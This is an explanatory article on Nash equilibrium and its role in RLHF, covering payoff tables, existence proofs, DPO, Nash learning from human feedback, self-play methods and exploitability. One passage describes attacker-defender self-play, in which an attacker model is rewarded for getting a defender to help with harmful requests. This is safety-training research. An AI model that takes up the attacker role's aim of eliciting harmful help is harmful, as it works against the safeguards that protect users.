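# Nash equilibrium as a model of interacting learners, and its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback

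## Games, learners and training on human comparisons

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and economists have used it ever since to predict the outcome when people or firms have different aims. Machine-learning researchers use it in much the same way for programs that learn alongside one another. One application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning a language model that only continues text into one that answers people usefully. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely.

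RLHF becomes a game when the learner's score also depends on something else that is learning, such as a rival model or a judge that keeps retraining. Otherwise it is an ordinary optimisation problem, with one learner and one score to raise. The idea of an equilibrium is much more useful in games where one side's gain is always the other side's loss, because equilibria are then well behaved and some training methods have proven guarantees. Most of those guarantees disappear when the two sides partly share interests.

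### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action. When each player acts only once, the whole game fits in a table. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives it these payoffs, with Row's number first:

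| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A player's best response is the strategy that maximises their own payoff with the other players' strategies held fixed. Defecting is therefore Row's best response whatever Column does, and the same reasoning applies to Column. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

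Players can also randomise with a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. A player's expected payoff is then the average of their payoffs in the table, weighted by the probability of each cell. In Garrido-Merchán's worked example, Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column, independently, with probability 0.25. Both cooperate with probability 0.125, only Row does with probability 0.375, only Column does with probability 0.125, and neither does with probability 0.375. Row's expected payoff is therefore 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375, and Column's is 2.625.

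Players gain nothing by randomising in the prisoner's dilemma, but some games have no equilibrium without it. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one player would have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player independently shows heads with probability one half.

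Matching pennies is a constant-sum game because the two payoffs add up to the same number in every cell. That number is zero, so the game is also zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs in the four cells add up to 6, 5, 5 and 2, so it is a general-sum game, one whose payoffs need not add up to a constant. The value of the constant in a constant-sum game matters very little. If two players always share one point, subtracting half a point from each gives a zero-sum game with the same best responses, which is why papers on language models use both "constant-sum" and "zero-sum" for the same game.

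Games also differ in the order of moves. Moves are simultaneous when no player knows the other's choice before making its own, even if they choose at different times. They are sequential when one player commits first and the other replies. Order makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is best either way. But in matching pennies, Column wins every round if Row has to put the coin down in plain view. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this distinction as one of the main ways to classify methods in their survey of game-based training, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*.

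### How a learner becomes a player

These definitions don't require a player to be a person or to reason about its opponent. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) define a game among $n$ learners. Learner $i$ controls its own parameters $w_i$, the numbers that training adjusts, and has a loss $\ell_i(w_1, \dots, w_n)$ to minimise. The parameters are the learner's strategy, and the negative of the loss is its payoff. This is a game because each loss depends on every learner's parameters, while each learner adjusts only its own. The definition reduces to ordinary training when there is a single learner, as *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) notes.

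Matching pennies is a simple example of this dependence. Suppose one program controls $p$, the probability that Row shows heads, and another controls $q$, the same probability for Column. Row's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and Column's is the negative of that. The slope of Row's payoff with respect to $p$ is $2(2q-1)$, so raising $p$ helps Row when $q$ is above one half and hurts Row when $q$ is below it. Column's program keeps changing $q$, so the direction that improves Row's payoff can change as well.

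If Column's program stops changing $q$, Row faces a fixed target and the difficulty goes away. More generally, Garrido-Merchán argues that treating the other learners as part of the environment is correct while they are frozen, but incorrect when they all change at once during training. Whether the learners change together is therefore a reasonable test of whether a training set-up needs game theory.

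A language model fits this framework fairly well. It can be viewed as a policy $\pi$ that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The responses are the actions, and the policy is a mixed strategy for every prompt. The definitions still apply, even though the payoff table would need a row for every possible text and so could never be written out. Calling the model a "best-responding learner" is an idealisation, because a model in training takes many small steps towards a higher payoff and does not compute a best response outright.

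### Standard RLHF, step by step

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to work on learning from preferences that two groups began independently in 2011. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), laid it out as the three steps that most later papers assume.

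Supervised fine-tuning comes first. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example responses, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those responses on about 13,000 prompts. The training minimises $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$ over the human-written responses, which is lowest when the model's distribution of responses matches the human one. The resulting model usually also serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the starting model that later training has to stay near.

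The second step turns human comparisons into a score. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any model of their choices has to allow for a good deal of disagreement. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

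$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The reward model is a neural network that learns such scores. In InstructGPT it was a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimises

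$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, this loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1, so disagreement among labelers ends up as a small gap between scores.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response to a prompt a single number, its reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the model's predictions, so only differences in reward matter. (InstructGPT's developers fixed the zero point by giving the human-written responses an average reward of 0.) Because each response has a single reward, the model always implies a ranking, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

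In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when $\pi$ often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never give. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. In practice, the training program samples a response, scores it with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses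 more likely. In this step, InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives as one of its purposes keeping the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves variety, since a policy under no restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. How strongly it restrains the policy is visible in the exact solution of the objective:

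$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, with rewards that differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the better one by about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and the weaker response all but vanishes, even though the reward model itself predicts that 27% of people would prefer it.

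Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model by running this solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

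$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes winners more likely and losers less likely relative to the reference policy, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training does not require sampling from the model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

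Neither procedure, as described so far, is a game under the frozen-opponent test. The reward model's training ends before the policy's begins, and DPO has only one learner.

### Which pairs have become players

Researchers have turned this kind of training into a game in several ways, which differ in who the players are. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, replace the reward model with a preference model, a learned function that takes two responses and gives the probability that a person prefers the first. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the other's. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. The approach, also called Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the equilibrium of this game using an algorithm called Nash-MD.

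*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) studies essentially the same game with payoffs scaled from −1 to 1, which makes it zero-sum. Its method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), needs only one copy of the policy. It samples several responses and rewards each according to how often it beats the others.

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) also sets a language model against a version of itself. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, train the new version to tell human-written responses from those of the previous version. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round. The procedure uses no human comparisons. Its target is the human text itself, and play is meant to end when the model's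 responses have the same distribution as the human ones, so an equilibrium of this game guarantees nothing about which responses people prefer.

The policy and its reward model also become players in a game once developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give the policy the KL-penalised objective above and give the reward model its own prediction error to minimise. The game is general-sum because these two quantities do not add up to a constant, and both players can improve or get worse at once. They treat the game as sequential, with the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower.

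The remaining pair is an attacker that writes harmful or misleading prompts and a defender that has to answer them safely. Researchers disagree about whether this game should be zero-sum. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, model it as zero-sum and have one model play both roles. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use two separate models and argue against zero-sum payoffs, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender fails can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to help with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. Gibberish then earns neither player a reward, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

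## What a Nash equilibrium is and when one exists

A training method that looks for an equilibrium of a game assumes that the game has one. A theorem guarantees this for games with finitely many actions if players can randomise, but not for games whose strategies are the weights of neural networks. Whether the equilibrium is unique, and whether it is good for the players, depends on the payoffs.

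### The definition and three small games

Suppose there are $n$ players. Player $i$ chooses a strategy $s_i$ from a set $S_i$ and receives a payoff $u_i(s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. A set of strategies $s^* = (s_1^*, \dots, s_n^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$ in $S_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

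With two players, this means that $s_1^*$ is a best response to $s_2^*$ and $s_2^*$ is a best response to $s_1^*$. The definition only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so two players can be at an equilibrium even if both would gain by changing strategies together.

Players who can randomise have infinitely many alternative strategies, but checking the equilibrium condition only requires comparing each player's strategy with that player's single actions. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is the weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so it can never exceed that of the best single action. Nash (1951) uses this in *Non-Cooperative Games* to show that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' strategies. If a player mixes several actions at an equilibrium, those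 actions must therefore all have the same expected payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated. A player loses 1 by being the only one to switch away from mutual defection, but gains 2 by being the only one to switch away from mutual cooperation.

The stag hunt has more than one equilibrium. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone:

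| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, since a player who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a player who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 3. A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies. If Column hunts stag with probability $q$, Row expects $4q$ from stag and 3 from hare, and these are equal when $q = 3/4$. The same calculation holds for Column, so it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag with probability 3/4, and each then has an expected payoff of 3. A small change in $q$ is enough to end Row's indifference. Row's only best response is to hunt stag for certain if $q = 0.76$, and hare for certain if $q = 0.74$.

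Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, and it is mixed. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and one player shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. The opponent then expects $c - b$ from rock, $a - c$ from paper and $b - a$ from scissors. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by showing each sign a third of the time, so both must get exactly 0 at an equilibrium. This means none of the opponent's three expected payoffs can be above 0. Since they add up to 0, all of them are 0, and so $a = b = c = 1/3$.

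### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash proved twice that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The earlier proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), is about a page long. It starts from the best-response map, which takes one strategy for each player and returns every combination of best responses to those strategies. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a combination in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The remaining step is to show that a fixed point exists.

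The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had shown in 1941 that such a map must have a fixed point if it meets three conditions. First, it acts on a set that is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. Second, it sends each point to a non-empty convex set of points. Third, it has a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of inputs approaches a limit and their outputs also approach a limit, the limit of the outputs is one of the outputs for the limit of the inputs.

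Finite games with mixing meet all of these conditions:

- A mixed strategy over finitely many actions is a list of probabilities. The possible lists form a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three, and these shapes are closed, bounded and convex.
- Every player has at least one best response, because a continuous payoff on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.
- If two mixed strategies are both best responses to the same opponents, so is any mixture of the two, because payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. The set of best responses is therefore convex.
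- Payoffs change continuously with everyone's probabilities, which gives the map a closed graph.

Matching pennies shows why mixing matters. Row's best response switches from tails to heads as Column's probability of heads passes one half. At exactly one half, every mixture is a best response. Plotted against Column's probability, Row's best response is a step with a vertical piece at one half. Column's best response, drawn on the same axes, crosses that vertical piece, and the crossing is the equilibrium. Without mixing, only the corners of the plot remain, and the best responses cycle through them without meeting, so there is no equilibrium.

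The 1951 proof replaces Kakutani's theorem with the older theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, by which any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. To use it, Nash needed a function that returns one new strategy for each player, not a set of best responses. For each action $a$, let $g_i(a)$ be the amount player $i$ would gain by switching entirely to that action, or 0 if switching would not help. The function then moves probability towards the actions that would help:

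$$s_i'(a) = \frac{s_i(a) + g_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(b)}$$

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, each would gain 2 by defecting, so each player's new probability of defecting is $2/3$ and of cooperating is $1/3$. If both defect, neither can gain by switching, so their probabilities stay the same.

Any fixed point of this function is an equilibrium. At least one action that a player uses does no better than the player's current average, so its $g_i$ is 0 and the numerator is its old probability. At a fixed point that probability is unchanged, so the denominator must be 1. All the gains are then 0, and no player can do better by switching.

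The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no practical way to find it, and in large general-sum games finding one can take impractically long. Nash also shows that symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and the same payoffs with the roles swapped, always have an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. A game between two language models over which response people prefer is symmetric, so one policy can fill both roles at equilibrium.

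The theorem covers language models in principle. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a cap on response length can produce only finitely many responses, so an equilibrium exists if the two players can choose any probabilities over them. In practice, players can only choose the weights of a network, which may not allow every choice of probabilities.

### Continuous strategies and neural networks

Weights vary continuously, so Nash's theorem for finite games does not apply to them directly. Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended it to continuous strategies in separate papers in 1952. In the version that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2009) give in their MIT lecture *Introduction to Game Theory*, a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises if every player's strategy set is closed, bounded and convex, every payoff is continuous, and each player's payoff is concave in that player's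 own strategy.

A concave payoff never dips below the straight line between two points on its graph, so it has no separate peaks. Concavity makes the set of best responses convex, as linearity did in the finite proof, because if two strategies tie for best, every strategy between them must be just as good. A weaker condition, quasi-concavity, is enough, because it also rules out a dip between two equally good strategies. If the payoff has two separate peaks, a small change in the opponent's strategy can make the best response jump from one to the other, and the jump may skip the point where an equilibrium would have been.

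*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a simple game that has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. One player picks a number $x$ and wants $\sin(x+y)$ to be low, while the other picks $y$ and wants it to be high. The second player can bring it to 1 for any $x$, and the first can bring it to −1 for any $y$. It can't be both at once, so for every pair of numbers at least one player would do better by changing theirs.

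Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a game with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded strategy sets always has a mixed equilibrium, even without concavity. In the sine game, the players reach one by each tossing a fair coin to choose between 0 and $\pi$, since the average payoff is then 0 whatever the other player does. But Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, point out that without concavity a mixed equilibrium generally needs infinitely many strategies. For neural networks, this would mean drawing at random from infinitely many networks, whereas developers usually train one network for each player.

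Payoffs are rarely concave in a network's weights, even when the game is as simple as matching pennies. Suppose Row's network has two weights and shows heads with probability $\sigma(w_1 w_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and Column always shows heads. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both make Row show heads about 98% of the time and earn about 0.96 on average. The weights (0, 0), halfway between them, make Row show heads half the time and earn 0 on average. The midpoint between two good sets of weights can be worse than both because very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

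The existence theorems no longer apply here, but an equilibrium can still exist. If both players in matching pennies use such a network, they are at an equilibrium whenever both sets of weights give heads a probability of one half. The weights affect the payoff only through the behaviour they produce, and neither player can do better by behaving differently. An equilibrium may not exist if the networks cannot produce the behaviour it requires. For example, if both networks could show heads only with probabilities below 0.4 or above 0.6, matching pennies would have no equilibrium.

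Many games between networks have payoffs that are concave in the functions or distributions the networks represent, though not in the weights. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) proves an approximate version of the minimax theorem, the central result on zero-sum games, for a large class of such games. Later papers call these games "hidden convex", and *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) treats them as one of the more promising routes to guarantees for neural networks. I think the theorem is only a partial solution, because it applies to networks flexible enough to come close to the behaviour an equilibrium requires and leaves open whether training finds the right weights.

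### Local equilibrium

The usual substitute is a local Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by a small change to its own strategy. That is, there is some distance $\delta > 0$ such that the equilibrium condition holds for every alternative within $\delta$ of $s_i^*$. This definition suits gradient-based training, which moves in small steps and uses only the slope of the payoff at the current parameters. At a local equilibrium away from the edge of the strategy set, each player's payoff has zero slope in that player's own parameters and does not curve upwards.

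Local equilibria can also fail to exist. In the sine game, the payoff's slopes in $x$ and $y$ are both $\cos(x+y)$, which is zero only where the payoff is 1 or −1. At 1, the player who wants a low payoff gains by moving in either direction, and at −1 the player who wants a high payoff does. Jin and colleagues also object that the definition ignores the order of moves. In many machine-learning games one player moves first, so something closer to a Stackelberg equilibrium is more suitable.

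A weaker condition is always possible to meet for smooth payoffs. It allows each player to gain up to a small amount $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. For zero-sum games, *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (2022) gives the condition under which such a point must exist as

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\Lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how fast the slopes of the payoff can change. The reason for the formula is that a player who starts from zero slope can gain at most $\Lambda\delta^2/2$ by moving a distance $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, that is less than $\varepsilon$ whichever way the payoff curves.

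This property is much weaker than it may sound. In the sine game $\Lambda$ is 2, so for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the distance can be up to 0.1. Any point with $x + y = \pi/2$ has the property. The player who wants a low payoff gains only 0.005 by moving 0.1, but would gain 2, the whole range of the payoff, by moving $\pi$.

### What changes when the payoffs add up to a constant

With two players, constant-sum games are much easier to reason about than general-sum games. The main reason is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a finite zero-sum game and let $u(x,y)$ be Row's payoff when Row plays the mixed strategy $x$ and Column plays $y$. The theorem is

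$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

The left side, max-min, is the most Row can guarantee if Column sees $x$ and then picks the reply that is worst for Row. The right side, min-max, is the least Column can hold Row to if Row sees $y$ first. A player never does worse by moving second, so the left side can't be larger than the right. In matching pennies, the two sides are −1 and 1 without mixing, but both are 0 with mixing, and it no longer matters whether the opponent knows your strategy in advance. When the two sides are equal, the number they share is called the value of the game.

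The theorem also implies that every equilibrium gives Row the same payoff, the value of the game. At an equilibrium, Row gets the best payoff available against Column's strategy, which is at least the min-max. Column's strategy also holds Row to the lowest payoff possible given Row's strategy, which is at most the max-min. Since the min-max and max-min are equal, Row's payoff must equal both. A game can have many equilibria, though a KL penalty can reduce them to one.

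General-sum games have no such single value. The three equilibria of the stag hunt pay each player 4, 3 and 3 respectively. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán gives, its equilibria pay the two players 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2/3 each. Knowing that the players reached an equilibrium therefore tells you little about how well either of them did.

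Equilibria of a two-player constant-sum game are also interchangeable. If Row takes its strategy from one equilibrium and Column from another, the result is still an equilibrium, because Row's strategy guarantees Row at least the value of the game whatever Column does, and Column's strategy prevents Row from getting more. Nash gives a game in which equilibria are not interchangeable. Each player has two actions, and both get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, but if Row follows one equilibrium and Column the other, both lose 10. Two developers who separately trained good players for a zero-sum game could pair them without coordinating, but in this game they would first have to agree on which action to play.

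Max-min equals min-max in every finite two-player game, provided that the players can mix. This follows from von Neumann's theorem, which applies to Row's payoffs alone, whatever Column's payoffs are. In Nash's game, both values are −4.5, which Row can guarantee by choosing at random. But Column has no reason to hurt Row, and Row gets 1 in both equilibria without mixing. In a general-sum game, then, max-min gives a floor for Row's payoff but doesn't predict what Row gets in equilibrium.

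The fourth difference is in computation. Row's best guarantee in a zero-sum game is the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The lecture notes *Non-cooperative games* write it as

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i x_i P_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0$$

where $P_{ij}$ is Row's payoff when Row plays action $i$ and Column plays $j$. Each constraint makes sure that Row gets at least $v$ on average against one of Column's actions. For example, change matching pennies so that Row wins 3 when both show heads, still wins 1 when both show tails, and still loses 1 when they differ. If Row shows heads with probability $x$, it earns $4x - 1$ against heads and $1 - 2x$ against tails. The smaller of these is largest at $x = 1/3$, where both equal 1/3. Column's matching problem also gives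 heads a probability of 1/3, so these two strategies form the equilibrium. Row shows heads less often than tails even though heads can win more, because otherwise Column would simply avoid it.

Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games, but linear programming can find correlated equilibria, in which the players can follow a shared random signal. Constant-sum games also have these advantages only when there are two players, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two payoffs.

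### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Trained models will rarely be exactly at an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far away they are. Exploitability adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

$$\mathrm{Exploitability}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s) \Big]$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán uses "exploitability" only for two-player zero-sum games and calls the general sum NashConv. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

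Suppose two copies of one program play rock-paper-scissors, and both show rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Each copy scores 0 on average, as it would at the equilibrium. But either copy could gain $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ by always showing paper, so the total exploitability is 0.5. A program's average score against itself is 0 in this game however badly it plays, so we can't use that score to detect the weakness.

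Calculating exploitability requires finding a best response, which is easy when there are three actions but infeasible when every possible text is an action. In large games, researchers can train a new opponent against the frozen player and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

Low exploitability does not mean that the players are doing well. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 4, because each of the two players could gain 2 by defecting. Mutual defection has an exploitability of zero, but it gives each player only a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

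## Why two best-responding learners can settle only at a Nash equilibrium

Exploitability measures how far learners are from an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain why they should end up near one. The usual explanation is that if two learners keep switching to their best responses to each other, they stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching. This argument depends on several assumptions about the learners, and it doesn't show that they will stop, or that either will do well if they do.

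### The argument

Suppose learner 1 uses strategy $x$ and learner 2 uses strategy $y$. They take turns, and each replaces its strategy with a best response to the other's. The argument assumes that:

1. each learner optimises only its own objective;
2. each treats the other's current strategy as fixed while it does so;
3. neither can commit to a strategy in order to influence the other;
4. the process comes to rest at some pair $(x^*, y^*)$.

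If the learners stop changing their strategies at $(x^*, y^*)$, learner 1 has looked for a better reply to $y^*$ and found none, so $x^*$ is a best response to $y^*$. Likewise, $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true if the strategies converge to $(x^*, y^*)$ without reaching it, provided that payoffs are continuous, because the best-response map then has a closed graph, the property that Nash's existence proof relies on.

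Two best-responding learners may not stay at a Nash equilibrium, even though neither would gain by leaving it. If the equilibrium is mixed, each player has infinitely many other strategies that do equally well, and so has no reason to keep playing the equilibrium one. John Harsanyi points this out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar.

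The assumption of separate objectives can fail when one network plays both roles. Training then adjusts a single set of weights and can stop where the gradients of the two roles' objectives cancel out, even though each role could still gain by changing alone.

The argument proves less about models trained by gradient steps, because their training stops when each learner's payoff has zero slope in its own parameters. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) defines a differential Nash equilibrium as a point where each payoff also curves strictly downwards in the player's own strategy. Such a point is always a local Nash equilibrium. According to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), every local Nash equilibrium is of this kind in almost all smooth games, so checking slopes and curvatures is nearly always enough to recognise one.

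A point where each player's payoff has zero slope in its own choice need not be a Nash equilibrium, even if training reliably ends there. Take a zero-sum game in which Row picks a number $x$, Column picks $y$, and Row receives $x^2/2 + 2xy + y^2$ from Column. Small simultaneous gradient steps converge to $x = y = 0$. But with $y$ at 0, Row's payoff is $x^2/2$, so $x = 0$ is Row's worst choice. Row stays there because when $x$ moves, Column changes $y$ in a way that reverses the slope of Row's payoff and pushes $x$ back.

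### What players have to know

Economists first defended Nash equilibrium as a prediction about people who reason about each other. Nash gave two justifications in his 1950 doctoral thesis and, according to Harold Kuhn, published neither anywhere else. One justification assumes that the players are rational, know the whole game and play it once. If a theory prescribes a strategy for every player, those strategies must form an equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew the prescription would depart from it. Eric van Damme notes that this argument works only if the prescription is unique, which is a problem in games like the stag hunt that have more than one equilibrium.

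Nash's other justification, the "mass-action" interpretation, does not depend on such reasoning and is much closer to machine learning. It assumes a large population of players for each role, from which randomly chosen members play the game repeatedly. The players need not know the game's structure, but they "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies". If they learn which actions do best and use only those, the average behaviour of the populations is an equilibrium.

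Jörgen Weibull shows at the same seminar that the result depends on how people adapt. If some of them switch to better-than-average actions whether or not anyone is using them, every state that doesn't change is a Nash equilibrium. This is not true if people only copy actions already in use. When everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, nothing changes because there is no defector to copy. That state is unstable, though, since a few defectors would do better and spread. Weibull proves that stable states are Nash equilibria under a broad class of imitation rules too.

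Reinforcement learning on a language model resembles imitation in that it reinforces responses the model has sampled. A much better response may never be sampled if its probability is negligible, so training can appear to have settled when the model is still far from a best response.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) argue in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that players need to know less about each other than economists had supposed. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, their choices form an equilibrium. Nobody has to know the others' payoffs or that the others are rational. In one example, two players are at an equilibrium although one of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational.

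Players can't easily know each other's choices in a game played once. Repeated training largely solves this problem, because each learner trains on data that the other's recent strategy helped to produce. Those data accurately reflect the other's current strategy once both learners stop changing, and the argument relies on their accuracy only then.

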